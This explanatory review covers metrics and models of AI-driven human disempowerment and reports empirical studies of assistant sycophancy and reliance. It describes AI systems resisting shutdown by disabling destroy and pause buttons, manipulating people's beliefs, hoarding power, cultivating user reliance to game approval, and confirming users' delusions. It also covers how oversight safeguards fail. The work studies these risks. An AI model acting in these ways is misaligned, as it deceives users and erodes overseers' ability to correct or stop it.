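| One of four outcomes at random, whatever she does | 0 bits | 0.50 | −2 bits |

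Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this form, including the logarithm and the exponent ζ, from a set of axioms. Among other things, the axioms require that relabelling the goals does not change the score, that unreachable goals add nothing to it, that scores for separate areas of choice add up, and that reliable options score higher than unreliable ones. The axioms allow any ζ above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly for symmetry, because full choice among *k* outcomes then scores log₂ *k* bits and pure chance among them scores −log₂ *k* bits.

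The 2026 version also gives a goal less weight the longer it takes to reach. Anyone using this version as a gauge should probably switch the discount off, because it would make faster service look like more control. At a discount of 1% a day, a choice between two permits that takes 60 days adds only 0.6 to the sum, while a single permit that the system imposes within a day adds 0.98.

### Buttons nobody can read

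*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests using formal measures of this kind but warns about what they can miss. If an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, that person has gained very little. Yet empowerment would score the remote extremely highly because its buttons have many distinguishable effects, and POWER would do the same because some sequence of presses would achieve almost any goal. Turner and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a lottery. A person could pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest scoring the best plan the agent knows about instead of the best plan that exists.

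Heitzig and Potham build this kind of limit into V. In the 2025 version, the robot computes the metric by assuming that people act partly from habit and that, when they deliberate, they choose better actions more often than worse ones. It also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out, so the calculation resembles finding their guaranteed value, which is the best result a person can secure whatever the other party does.

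They apply the model to a robot that can do task A or task B and offers a person two buttons. Suppose the robot labels the buttons and makes a binding promise to respect the labels, and she presses the right button 95% of the time, whichever task she wants. W is then log₂(2 × 0.95²), or 0.85 bits. Without labels she can only guess, so she presses the right button half the time and W is −1 bit, which is worse than the 0 bits she would have if the robot did A without asking. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without the labels.

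Long menus are a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the formula gives the highest score to a menu of 19 options, from which she would pick the right one only about 53% of the time. A menu of five, from which she would pick correctly 83% of the time, scores lower (1.8 bits against 2.4). Many people would prefer the shorter menu. Raising ζ to 4 reduces the highest-scoring length to about six. Setting ζ therefore requires a judgement about how much reliability matters, and analysts could reasonably differ.

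### Who writes the list of goals

W depends on its list of goals as heavily as POWER depends on its prior. If the list treats 16 colours of bus as 16 separate goals, a resident who may choose the colour scores 4 bits, while one who may decide whether the bus runs at all scores 1. Heitzig and Potham accept that the list is open to honest mistakes and manipulation, since some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose what goes on the list. But this brings back the problem of the useless switchboard, because every pattern of switches is a different state and so counts as a separate goal.

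The problem is smaller when tracking change over time. If the town had drawn up its list before automation and kept it fixed, a fall from 3 bits to 1 would still be informative, even if the starting figure depended partly on arbitrary choices in drafting the list. Revising the list later would be risky, particularly if the people who run the system did it.

### From one person to many

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that serves a single user can disempower a bystander. Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, and an assistant that optimises only for the user will take them. In tests that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the computer-generated environments.

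Heitzig and Potham's robot considers everybody but gives extra weight to the people with the least control. Each person contributes 2^(−ξW) to a total that the robot tries to keep low, where W is the person's control in bits and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least. With ξ = 1, two residents with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 1. If one of them loses her last choice, her contribution alone rises to 1. The other's contribution is always above 0, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss.

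This protection can fail with only three residents. Their total starts at 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, it falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Under the general rule in the 2026 paper, a person's last bit is safe against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. Protecting one resident against 1,000 neighbours therefore requires a ξ of about 10.

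A worse problem is that individual scores can rise when people lose political power. Suppose 10,001 residents vote between two policies, and a given voter can assume nothing about how the others will vote. Whichever policy she supports has about a 50.4% chance of winning, and her W is about −0.98 bits. If a ruler abolishes the vote and always imposes the first policy, her W rises to 0, as does every other resident's. The calculation is correct, because one voter in 10,001 has very little control and the metric penalises uncertainty, but a measure that behaved this way would mislead anyone using it to detect political disempowerment.

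In a footnote of the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest solving this by computing the power of groups to reach goals together. Voters acting jointly can secure either policy, so they have 1 bit of power, while under the ruler they have none. The paper does not develop the idea, and 10,001 people who could secure a policy by voting together may have no practical way to organise themselves to do so.

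### Why a good gauge may be a bad target

Heitzig and Potham designed their metric as a goal for AI systems rather than a gauge. They want these systems to raise long-term human power without trying to guess what any particular person wants. According to their 2026 paper, the side effects might include the system manipulating people's beliefs, sometimes refusing to let them pause or destroy it, widening the gap in power between individual people and AI systems, and moving power between people or between periods.

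Their 2025 paper shows how the manipulation could arise. Two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches her goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, she is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. A rational person who expects the other to defect will cooperate, because that gives her a 1/3 chance instead of 1/6. The robot gets both to cooperate by convincing each that the other is about to defect, and this achieves a higher combined score than telling the truth would.

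A second example from Heitzig and Potham resembles relative disempowerment. A robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and fewer than half of the switches have labels that people can read. The robot hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because giving people switches they cannot use would only delay the next box. The person's score rises with every box, but the robot's power rises faster. A plot of W for humans alone would show steady improvement, so a measure of relative disempowerment has to include the AI's power too.

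In most of the cases the 2026 paper analyses, the robot disables the button that would destroy it but leaves the pause button working. The more people would lose without the robot's help, the more likely it is to disable the pause button too. Dependence would therefore reduce people's ability to interrupt the system they depend on. One remedy in the paper is to make the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people. The same idea is useful for measurement, since an analyst could compute residents' W with the system running and again with it switched off.

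Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they raise total human power, so it is unclear whether they are bad. That reply works only if the metric captures everything people mean by power, and they say it almost certainly does not. They would therefore have the AI maximise it only "softly", choosing high-scoring actions more often without always taking the top one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are stricter about a related statistic of their own, calling it "a monitor rather than a training signal", because rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts the measurement. People can game a practical indicator too, but a capable optimiser would search much harder for ways to do so.

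### From toy worlds to a town

What researchers have computed so far is small. Heitzig and Potham's test used a simulated person on a small grid of squares, shut in behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, although it never knew which square the person wanted to reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and compared how the measures ranked them. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with W was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These worlds favoured agreement, because they contained no useless switches and no misleading buttons. (Heitzig is an author of that paper too, so it is not an independent test of his metric.)

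Nobody appears to have computed any of the three measures for a real town, company or country, and the 2026 paper still calls for tests with real people. Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation required. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", and choosing among eight actions a day for ten days gives over a billion possible sequences. Computing POWER requires finding the best plan for every goal in the prior. Faster computers and better approximations will help with these calculations, but they will not show what would happen if people tried things they have not tried, which the measures also require.

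Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do offer one quantity that an analyst could estimate from ordinary records. It compares *p*, how often people get what they are pursuing, with *q*, how often the same outcomes would have satisfied a goal picked at random from the list:

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

The result is a lower bound on how much the outcomes reveal about what people wanted. If there are eight goals, each outcome satisfies exactly one of them, and people succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 2.25 bits. If the system instead gives everyone the same service, and that service satisfies all eight goals, then *p* and *q* are both 1 and the bound is 0, even though everyone got what they wanted.

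The statistic is also positive when a system reliably denies people what they ask for, so the analyst has to check that *p* is larger than *q*. The analyst also has to assume that people hold each goal on the list equally often, and needs a record of what each person was trying to do. Residents who have given up asking leave no such record. To include them, the council would have to send people to try for goals on the list, including those nobody requests any more.

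## A model in which approval rises as a user loses control

Empowerment, POWER and W each measure a person's control at one moment. They don't explain why control would fall over time, or what would happen to a user's ratings as it fell. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models both.

The model concerns an AI that can only give advice. Some safety researchers have long proposed restricting AI systems in this way, an approach known as boxing. Such an AI can change the world only when somebody acts on its answers, and people are free to ignore them. Oberman objects that people's readiness to ignore advice changes over the course of a relationship. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check the route at first. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and couldn't work out the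 route alone. Her goals haven't changed, and she never felt that she was losing anything.

### How influence grows

The central quantity is the influence coefficient, ε (epsilon), which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. At zero she ignores the adviser completely, and at 1 it is in effect acting through her. The coefficient changes after every message:

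next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering message or one that encourages dependence. The factor 1 − ε means there is less influence left to gain as ε rises, and δ (delta) is the share of existing influence that fades each round. If every message builds reliance at the same rate, ε settles at η/(η + δ), so even messages that build reliance weakly can lead to heavy reliance if influence fades slowly.

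There is some evidence that messages differ in this way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People generally preferred to take such matters to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The effect is fairly small, and it concerns whom people want to ask for advice rather than whether they follow it.

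### Guaranteed value

An adviser may use its influence well or badly. To measure control separately from the adviser's behaviour, Oberman uses guaranteed value, which for a person taking advice is

G(s, ε) = max over her plans of [min over the adviser's messages of V]

V is the total value she gets, judged by her own original goals, when she starts in state s and the adviser has influence ε. She picks the plan that does best against the worst messages the adviser could send. Taking the minimum over these messages makes V depend on what the adviser could do to her, even if it never does so, which formalizes Pettit's point about the kind master.

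Guaranteed value cannot rise as ε rises. An adviser with an influence of 0.5 can do anything an adviser with 0.3 could do, by using the extra 0.2 to recommend whatever the person was going to do anyway. The worst outcome at 0.3 is therefore still possible at 0.5, and worse ones may be too. This assumes that the adviser can recommend any action the person could take, which is reasonable for a chatbot that can write almost any text.

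In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between A, a hard task that she values at 1, and B, an easy alternative worth nothing to her. Left alone, she always does A. If the adviser always recommends B, she does A only when she ignores the advice, so her guaranteed value is 1 − ε per round. If the adviser always recommends A, she gets 1 every round, but her guaranteed value is still 1 − ε because she could not protect herself if the recommendations changed.

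### When cultivating reliance pays

The adviser in the model wants approval, and the approval it receives in each round is

*q* + αε

The first term, *q*, is the approval due to the message's content. The second is a bonus from reliance, because a user who already defers to the adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher. The size of the bonus depends on α. In each round the adviser either answers as helpfully as it can or cultivates reliance with a message that is engaging but slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance lowers approval by *c* now and raises ε for later rounds.

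How much the adviser cares about later rounds is its patience, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is zero and the adviser sends one cultivating message. It loses *c* immediately. In the next round ε is higher by η, which brings in αη of extra approval, and each later round brings in a little less as influence fades and the future counts for less. The extra approval adds up to αηγ / [1 − γ(1 − δ)]. Setting this equal to *c* and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

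γ* = *c* / [αη + *c*(1 − δ)]

An adviser whose patience is at or below the threshold does best by always answering, and any influence it has fades if δ is above zero. A more patient adviser does better by cultivating, at least while ε is low. If influence does not fade, this more patient adviser does best to cultivate from the start and stop when ε reaches 1 − *c*(1 − γ)/(αηγ), because each message adds less influence than the one before. The aim of maximising long-run approval is enough to produce this result, without any hidden aim.

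Patience here stands for how long the relationship lasts and how much the system remembers of it. The same reward could therefore lead to plain answers in a short deployment and to cultivation in a long one. It is unclear where current assistants fall. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers mostly train language models on judgements of single sessions, which suggests low patience, but that customer-retention targets reward longer relationships.

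### The example in numbers

Oberman sets α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The patience threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a patience of 0.95 is above it, and should cultivate until ε passes about 0.47. Starting from zero, that takes 64 rounds. If a plain answer earns 1 point of approval when ε is zero, the relationship develops like this:

| Cultivating messages so far | Influence (ε) | Approval of the next message | Guaranteed value per round |
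|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 64 (then plain answers) | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.53 |

Approval first dips by 0.1 because the cultivating messages are less useful. After 11 of these messages, approval passes the level it would have had with plain answers, and it ends about 0.47 higher. Over the same period, the person loses almost half of what she could guarantee herself. She also actually gets less, because this adviser always recommends B.

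Because of the dip, an answering version of this adviser would have higher average approval than a cultivating one in any test of up to 22 rounds. The cultivating version would have higher average approval in every longer test. A developer who extended the test past 22 rounds to get better evidence of what users like would therefore switch to the version that reduces users' control.

An adviser with a patience of 0.99 goes further, cultivating until ε reaches about 0.90. But if just 5% of influence faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, so the adviser with a patience of 0.95 would never cultivate. Oberman chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show how much influence a real assistant has.

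### Why sixteen rounds differ from fifteen

Now suppose that the relationship is cut into sessions and ε returns to zero after each one. A cultivating message in the first round still costs 0.1, but it earns extra approval only until the session ends. In a session of *n* rounds the return is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(*n* − 1))

A cultivation message sent in the first round of a 15-round session produces a gain of about 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, just less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session, the gain is about 0.102, just more than the loss. Messages sent later have fewer rounds in which to make up the loss, so the best policy in 15-round sessions includes no cultivation.

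The harm grows gradually as sessions lengthen beyond 15 rounds. In a 16-round session, only the first cultivating message is worth sending, and it raises ε to 0.01. In a 50-round session, 27 messages are worth sending, and they raise ε to about 0.24. The boundary also moves a long way if the assumptions change. If each cultivating message built reliance twice as fast, cultivation would become worthwhile in sessions of seven rounds. A company would need to measure how quickly its own users come to rely on its system before it could use the figure of 15.

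### What each safeguard limits

Oberman divides a person's loss into two parts. Displacement loss is the damage from advice she has already followed. If she sold her house on bad advice, ignoring the adviser from now on will not get it back. Channel loss is how much less she can guarantee from her present position because some of her behaviour now follows the adviser. Oberman subtracts a credit from the sum if the adviser's actual messages are better for her than the worst it could send.

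Three common safeguards affect these losses differently:

| Safeguard | Channel loss | Displacement loss | Incentive to cultivate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time check at launch | No limit | No limit | Unchanged |
| Cap on influence | Limited | No limit | Remains while there is room below the cap |
| Periodic reset | No general limit | No limit | Removed if sessions are short enough |

A one-time check at launch might correctly find that users ignore the adviser, but this does not limit ε later. Oberman adds a rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current ε, and shows that every message passes. They pass partly because the limit rises along with the influence. A fixed limit of 0.1 would catch an adviser once it used more influence than that. But it would still miss the build-up of influence, since a message can increase reliance while recommending what the person was about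 to do anyway.

A cap has to come from outside the conversation. One way to impose it would be a rule that people decide some cases without seeing any advice. If they did so in one case out of five, ε could not exceed 0.8. Oberman proves that with a cap of ε, the channel loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², but this general limit is loose. At a patience of 0.95, the most anyone could lose is 20, so the formula is informative only for caps below 0.05, which would mean deciding more than 19 cases in 20 unaided. In the example with A and B, a cap of 0.01 gives a limit of 4, while the actual loss is 0.2.

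Even a strict cap cannot undo past steering. Suppose a person is in a good situation and the adviser keeps recommending an irreversible step into a worthless one. With ε held at 0.05, she has only about an 8% chance of still being in the good situation after 50 rounds. The cap does limit her expected loss as she would have judged it on the first day, when distant losses counted for little, and in this case that loss is 9.7 out of 20. But by round 50 she has probably lost everything.

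If sessions are short enough, a reset removes the reason to cultivate influence, but it does not stop an adviser that builds influence for some other reason. At η = 0.2, such an adviser's influence can reach about 0.87 by the tenth round of a single session.

The reset may also fail in practice. Oberman presents it as a memory wipe, but ε describes the user's behaviour, which deleting the assistant's memory may not change. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over that time they reported becoming more willing to take its advice and finding it more useful, even when it remembered nothing between sessions. The increases were small, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else about the week could have contributed. A developer relying on a reset would still have to check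 that users' habits had changed, perhaps after a break from the system.

### Measuring reliance over time

In this example, a company could miss the loss of control if it relied on the two measures it is most likely to collect, approval and reviews of individual messages. Approval rises as control falls, and no single message changes ε by more than 0.01. This suggests measuring ε itself, repeatedly and for the same users.

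A study can measure how much people rely on advice by recording each person's own choice before showing the advice, then counting how often people switch when the two disagree. This is better than counting how often people follow advice, which would overstate their reliance because they might have made the same choice anyway. Repeating the measurement every few months would show a trend. The method has two weaknesses: asking for a choice first may itself make people rely less on the advice, and switching is sensible when the advice is better than the person's own choice. Including some cases in which the advice is known to be wrong would help with the second problem.

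Ratings of the adviser cannot replace this measurement. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. People can evidently rate an adviser highly even when it has little or no influence on them, at least over a single decision about generosity.

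Investigators should also report guaranteed value separately from the credit for good behaviour. If an adviser has an influence of 0.47 and always recommends A, the person's channel loss is 0.47 per round and the credit is 0.47, so Oberman's overall index of loss is zero. That figure correctly describes how the person is doing, but on its own it would hide that she can now guarantee herself only 0.53.

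### How well the assumptions hold up

Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, putting α into the reward without deriving it from anything about users. If α were zero, cultivation would never increase the total reward.

The closest test of this assumption so far had mixed results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI behaved like a friend. Over the month, people found the friendlier versions less engaging but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. As the model would predict, 45% of participants came to both like the AI more and want it more. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Wanting to talk to an AI is only loosely related to doing what it recommends.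 Still, for the 23%, approval could fall as reliance grew, so a company would be wrong to treat a drop in ratings as a sign that users were becoming more independent.

The same trial casts doubt on the assumption that cultivation lowers immediate approval. In the first conversation, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to four points. If messages that build reliance also win approval immediately, then *c* is negative and the adviser gains from cultivation however impatient it is. Short sessions would then offer no protection. Oberman's case for resets depends on *c* being positive, which may well not be true for friendly or flattering messages.

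The equation for ε is also much simpler than real behaviour. It leaves out whether the advice is good, and the example starts with a user who does not rely on the advice at all. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for particular answers. In the last conversation of one experiment, the AI argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure of. When participants had been told the correct answer after each earlier conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. In another experiment without feedback,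 reliance was high from the first conversation, and repetition alone did not change it.

Five short conversations cannot rule out slow growth over months, and these advisers were trying to win arguments, not build reliance. But a high starting level would change what an investigator should look for. If ε began at 0.5, the adviser in Oberman's example would already be past the point where cultivation stops being worthwhile, so it would give plain answers, and approval and reliance would stay flat. The person's guaranteed value would be 0.5 from the first day. The level of reliance therefore matters as well as the trend, and whether users ever find out that advice was wrong may matter more than either.

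Some of the model's other simplifications make the loss look larger than it is. A person in the model either obeys the advice or acts as though she had never seen it. She cannot use it to form her own plan, for instance by inferring from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choosing a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can do this has at least as much guaranteed value as the model gives her. At an influence of 1, the two values are equal because she never acts on her own plan.

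Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Oberman judges every outcome by the goals the person had at the start and doesn't consider that the adviser might change them. If she came to prefer B, she would see nothing wrong with the last row of the table. The model also compares her with an unassisted self whose abilities never fade. If her own skills do fade, her loss is larger than the model shows, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore them. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this kind of loss with an AI that has no incentive to cultivate anyone. People hand over more work because the AI does it better, and in some cases they end up performing worse than if they had never used it.

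## What user ratings and conversation records show

Oberman's model assumes that users approve of an adviser more as they come to rely on it. Companies that run AI assistants have evidence about this, because users rate some conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large analysis of this kind, and it used conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

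### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she normally would not. Or she might know the facts and her own values but, because she is short of time, send in an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position.

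Situational disempowerment differs from losing control because its definition concerns what happens to people, not what they can do. The woman who sent the misleading comment could still have written her own. Sharma and colleagues also exclude people who lose a skill they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars once they have GPS. By this standard, most residents of the automated town would not be disempowered. They correctly believe that the buses run on time, sincerely want punctual buses, and do nothing that conflicts with their values. The rate of situational disempowerment can therefore be low even when residents have completely lost control over the timetable.

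Transcripts rarely show what a person deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, and so could override the patient's wishes even if the doctor never does. They counted disempowerment as "actualized" only if the user wrote something indicating that it had happened.

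### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

The main sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from counts and Claude's summaries of groups of similar conversations.

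Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Kind of distortion potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | A user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

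At a rate of 0.076%, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

Rates also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (nearer 9.5% on Anthropic's own chart), compared with roughly 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of use, so the overall average depends heavily on its share. The average would fall if Anthropic gained many more programmers as customers, even if its relationship advice stayed the same.

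In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", or agreed with others that they were prophets. Usually the user already held the false belief and Claude endorsed it. In the value-judgement cases, Claude declared partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In the action cases, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. Users usually asked for this kind of help, and few of them pushed back.

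The reliability of these rates depends on Opus, the model that assigned them. To check its ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

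The first stage of filtering also missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, so the true rates could be a little higher. False alarms could mean the true rates are lower, and by a larger amount. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in roughly 1,100 of the 110,000 conversations it read. If it mislabeled one conversation in 200 as severe, about half of the 1,100 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations is far too small to detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The large differences between topics are probably more reliable than any single rate.

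### Ratings of distorting conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The approval rate was higher than this average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. It was well below average where users showed signs of having acted on distorted value judgements or on the AI's scripts, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

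Sharma and colleagues argue that if people noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, their ratings should show it. This seems right, and because the ratings were higher instead, a company watching only its approval ratings would get no warning. It is much harder to conclude that people prefer conversations that could disempower them, because at least three other things could have raised the ratings.

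The way the categories are defined may partly explain why flagged conversations get more thumbs-up ratings. The instructions given to Opus treat pushback as a sign that the user is thinking independently, and give the severe rating for reality distortion only when users rarely or never push back. People who argue with Claude are therefore less likely to be in the flagged group, and presumably also less likely to give a thumbs-up. Conversation length may matter too. Many flagged conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant's answers tend not to stay that long.

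The third is timing. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. Average approval from June to October 2025 was about three percentage points above the study's baseline, which was the average for the whole period. Flagged conversations could therefore exceed the baseline by up to about that much even if users were indifferent to disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues did check whether differences between topics could explain the result, and found the same pattern in every topic.

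Claude became better at ordinary tasks during that year, which could explain the higher ratings, so the two trends together don't establish that users were growing happier as they lost their independence. The improvement could also explain some of the rise in disempowerment potential. As Sharma and colleagues point out, if fewer people were complaining about broken code, personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, so the sample probably over-represents those who had a very good or very bad experience.

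### Regret as an indicator

Much of the drop in approval among people who had acted on Claude's advice follows from how Sharma and colleagues defined this group, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems that users eventually notice when something has gone wrong. They counted an action only if the user had acted because of the AI and had expressed regret, resentment or a sense that the action did not reflect their own judgement. For example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Someone who sent a similar message and was delighted with the result would not have counted, nor would someone who lost a friend over it but never told Claude. Anthropic's summary, that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them, is therefore too broad.

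The rule for false beliefs, by contrast, did not require regret. A user could qualify by, for instance, thanking Claude for opening their eyes to something untrue. Satisfied users write such messages, so high approval in this group is unsurprising. The result for value judgements is weaker still. Sharma and colleagues found no actualized cases in the December sample and had no confirmed example on which to test their classifier, so the low approval there probably rests on very few conversations.

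Regret is still worth measuring because, unlike an immediate rating, it can reflect what happened after a decision. But this method detects regret only if people find out how things went, connect the outcome with the AI's advice, and say so in the same conversation. Signs of actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, and signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues consider both figures likely lower bounds.

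Regret is least reliable as a measure when the AI has changed what a person believes. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. People whose preferences had adapted to a loss would not regret it either. A developer could improve the measure by asking a random sample of users, a month after they asked for advice, what they did and whether they would do it again. This would at least include people who never came back to complain.

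### Experiments on flattery and approval

A user's rating of a conversation doesn't show how that user would have rated a different answer. Experiments can provide a comparison by randomly assigning people to different assistants.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or did not. The flattered participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers higher and trusted it more. This is much better evidence than the Claude ratings that people can approve of an AI that affects them badly, because the researchers decided who received the flattery.

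False beliefs can have the same effect on ratings. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and shifted beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, than those who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the change in belief, but nobody could have known from the ratings that a correction was needed.

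Even continued use is weak evidence that people are better off. The title of a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) gives its main result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day and spent more time with people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again. Loneliness is an aspect of wellbeing, not control, so the trial shows only that people may keep choosing a product that makes their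 lives slightly worse in some respect.

Approval matters more if companies train on it. Developers often train an assistant to get high scores from a preference model, which learns from human judgements how to score answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each conversation and checked which ones the model scored highest. Selecting for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. At least for single answers, then, this preference model did not seem to reward reliance as Oberman assumes, but it did not discourage disempowering replies either.

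The examples from this test also show how hard it is to decide which replies are disempowering. In one, a three-year-old is having a tantrum because his parent turned off the television, and the parent asks whether to allow ten more minutes. Both replies say to hold firm and suggest what to tell the child. The reply labelled as disempowering simply gives instructions, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and ends with a question. The preference model scored the first at 1.25 and the second at 0.56. A parent dealing with a tantrum could reasonably prefer the first reply too, and it is hard to see what control they would lose by getting a direct answer. Some of the approval for "disempowering" conversations may come from people who wanted to delegate a small decision and were pleased with the result.

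### Covert persuasion and its small effect

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can gradually change users' opinions without their noticing, as might be expected of assistants that people like and trust. The study followed 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

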